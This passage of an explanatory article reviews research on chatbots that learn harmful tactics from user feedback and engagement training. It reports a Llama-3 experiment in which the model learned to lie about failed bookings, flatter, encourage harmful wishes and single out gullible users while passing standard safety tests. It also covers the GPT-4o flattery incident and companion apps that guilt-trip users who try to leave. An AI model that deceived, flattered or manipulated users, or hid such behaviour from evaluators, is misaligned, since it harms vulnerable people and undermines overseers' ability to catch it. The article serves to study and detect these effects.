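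The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training, and tried four situations:

| Situation | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| A booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
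| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | Advice that led them to try it and enjoy it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Most of it had been rare before then, although the model already tended to agree with users about politics. Nobody instructed the chatbot to lie or flatter. It had probably learned to do both from human text, and then learned through training when they earned higher ratings.

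Realistically, not every user would reward encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also tested the first situation with a population in which only 2% did. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It distinguished them by clues in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The result held even when the users' descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

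This kind of targeting is hard to catch. A tester who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from susceptible users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

The safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harm, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

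Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the chatbot wasn't rewarded for bringing users back. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, it was unstable and didn't increase the harmful behaviour much. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to exploit a small group of users without being told who they are, but not that it would learn to make them use it compulsively.

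Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Small trials had suggested that users liked the new version, though some expert testers had said it seemed slightly off.

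On this account, the model learned the extra flattery without anyone at OpenAI asking for it. But several things changed at once, and the company didn't publish a test of the effect of the ratings alone. As in the experiment, the ratings measured approval, not how long people stayed.

### Chatbots that keep the conversation going

Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, reported in 2023 that they had trained a model to score chatbot replies using signs of engagement from past conversations. The chatbot wrote several possible replies, and the app sent one that scored well. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the average conversation became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

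This is clear evidence that selecting replies for engagement can hold people's attention, but the researchers didn't establish which qualities of the replies were responsible. People may have stayed because the chatbot became funnier and more coherent, or because it became harder to leave.

There appears to be no public study from 2026 in which researchers trained a chatbot or a personal agent for retention and then examined the tactics it learned. Besides prolonging a chat, a personal agent could, for example, choose when to message someone or hold back part of an answer until the next day.

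*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined how six companion apps, including Chai, respond when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, some pressured the user with questions, and others ignored the goodbye.

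About 31% of the 1,200 replies were manipulative. In further experiments, such replies led participants to send more messages after saying goodbye, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This is good evidence that a tactic can prolong use without making it more pleasant. But participants found the tactics manipulative and said they would be more likely to stop using the app, so a company that measured only the length of conversations would miss the increased risk of losing users.

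One tactic was to hint at something interesting, such as a photo, just as the user was leaving. This resembles the uncertain cues in the animal experiments, because the user has to stay to find out what it is. But a single teaser isn't a reinforcement schedule, and the study didn't test whether the apps varied how often teasers led to a reward.

The source of the tactics is also unclear. A company might have told its chatbot to discourage people from leaving, or training on engagement might have favoured replies that did. The chatbot might also have copied clingy characters from fiction. On apps such as Character.ai, ordinary users can create the characters, so a user's description of a jealous girlfriend could be enough to produce them. The wellbeing app Flourish produced no manipulative farewells, so companion chatbots don't inevitably behave this way.

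A company could test whether its model's guilt trips come from engagement training or from the character's instructions by saying the same goodbyes to the model before and after that training, with and without the instructions. If the guilt trips appeared only after training, the model would have learned to use them. If they disappeared when the company removed the instructions, the instructions would be the more likely cause.

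### Has any deployed system learned a slot machine's tactics?

No deployed system is publicly known to have learned on its own to use near-misses or a variable-ratio schedule. Most of the systems described here had little opportunity to do so. Duolingo's algorithm chose among prewritten messages, and Facebook's could only send or drop a notification, so neither could create a display in which the user almost wins a prize. A chatbot could write a near-miss into a game or a story, but nobody seems to have tested whether training chatbots for engagement makes them do this more often.

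A feed controls the order of its posts, so it has more freedom to space out the best ones, as in Hébert and Zhong's model. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because an ordinary ranker also mixes good and bad posts when its predictions are wrong.

A platform could check whether its ranker learns to space out rewards by having two versions rank the same posts for the same people. One would be trained to predict the next click, and the other would be trained on the length of the whole session. The second version would have learned to space out rewards if it regularly delayed posts it predicted people would like, and people scrolled for longer as a result. The platform would then have to ask people whether they were glad they had stayed.
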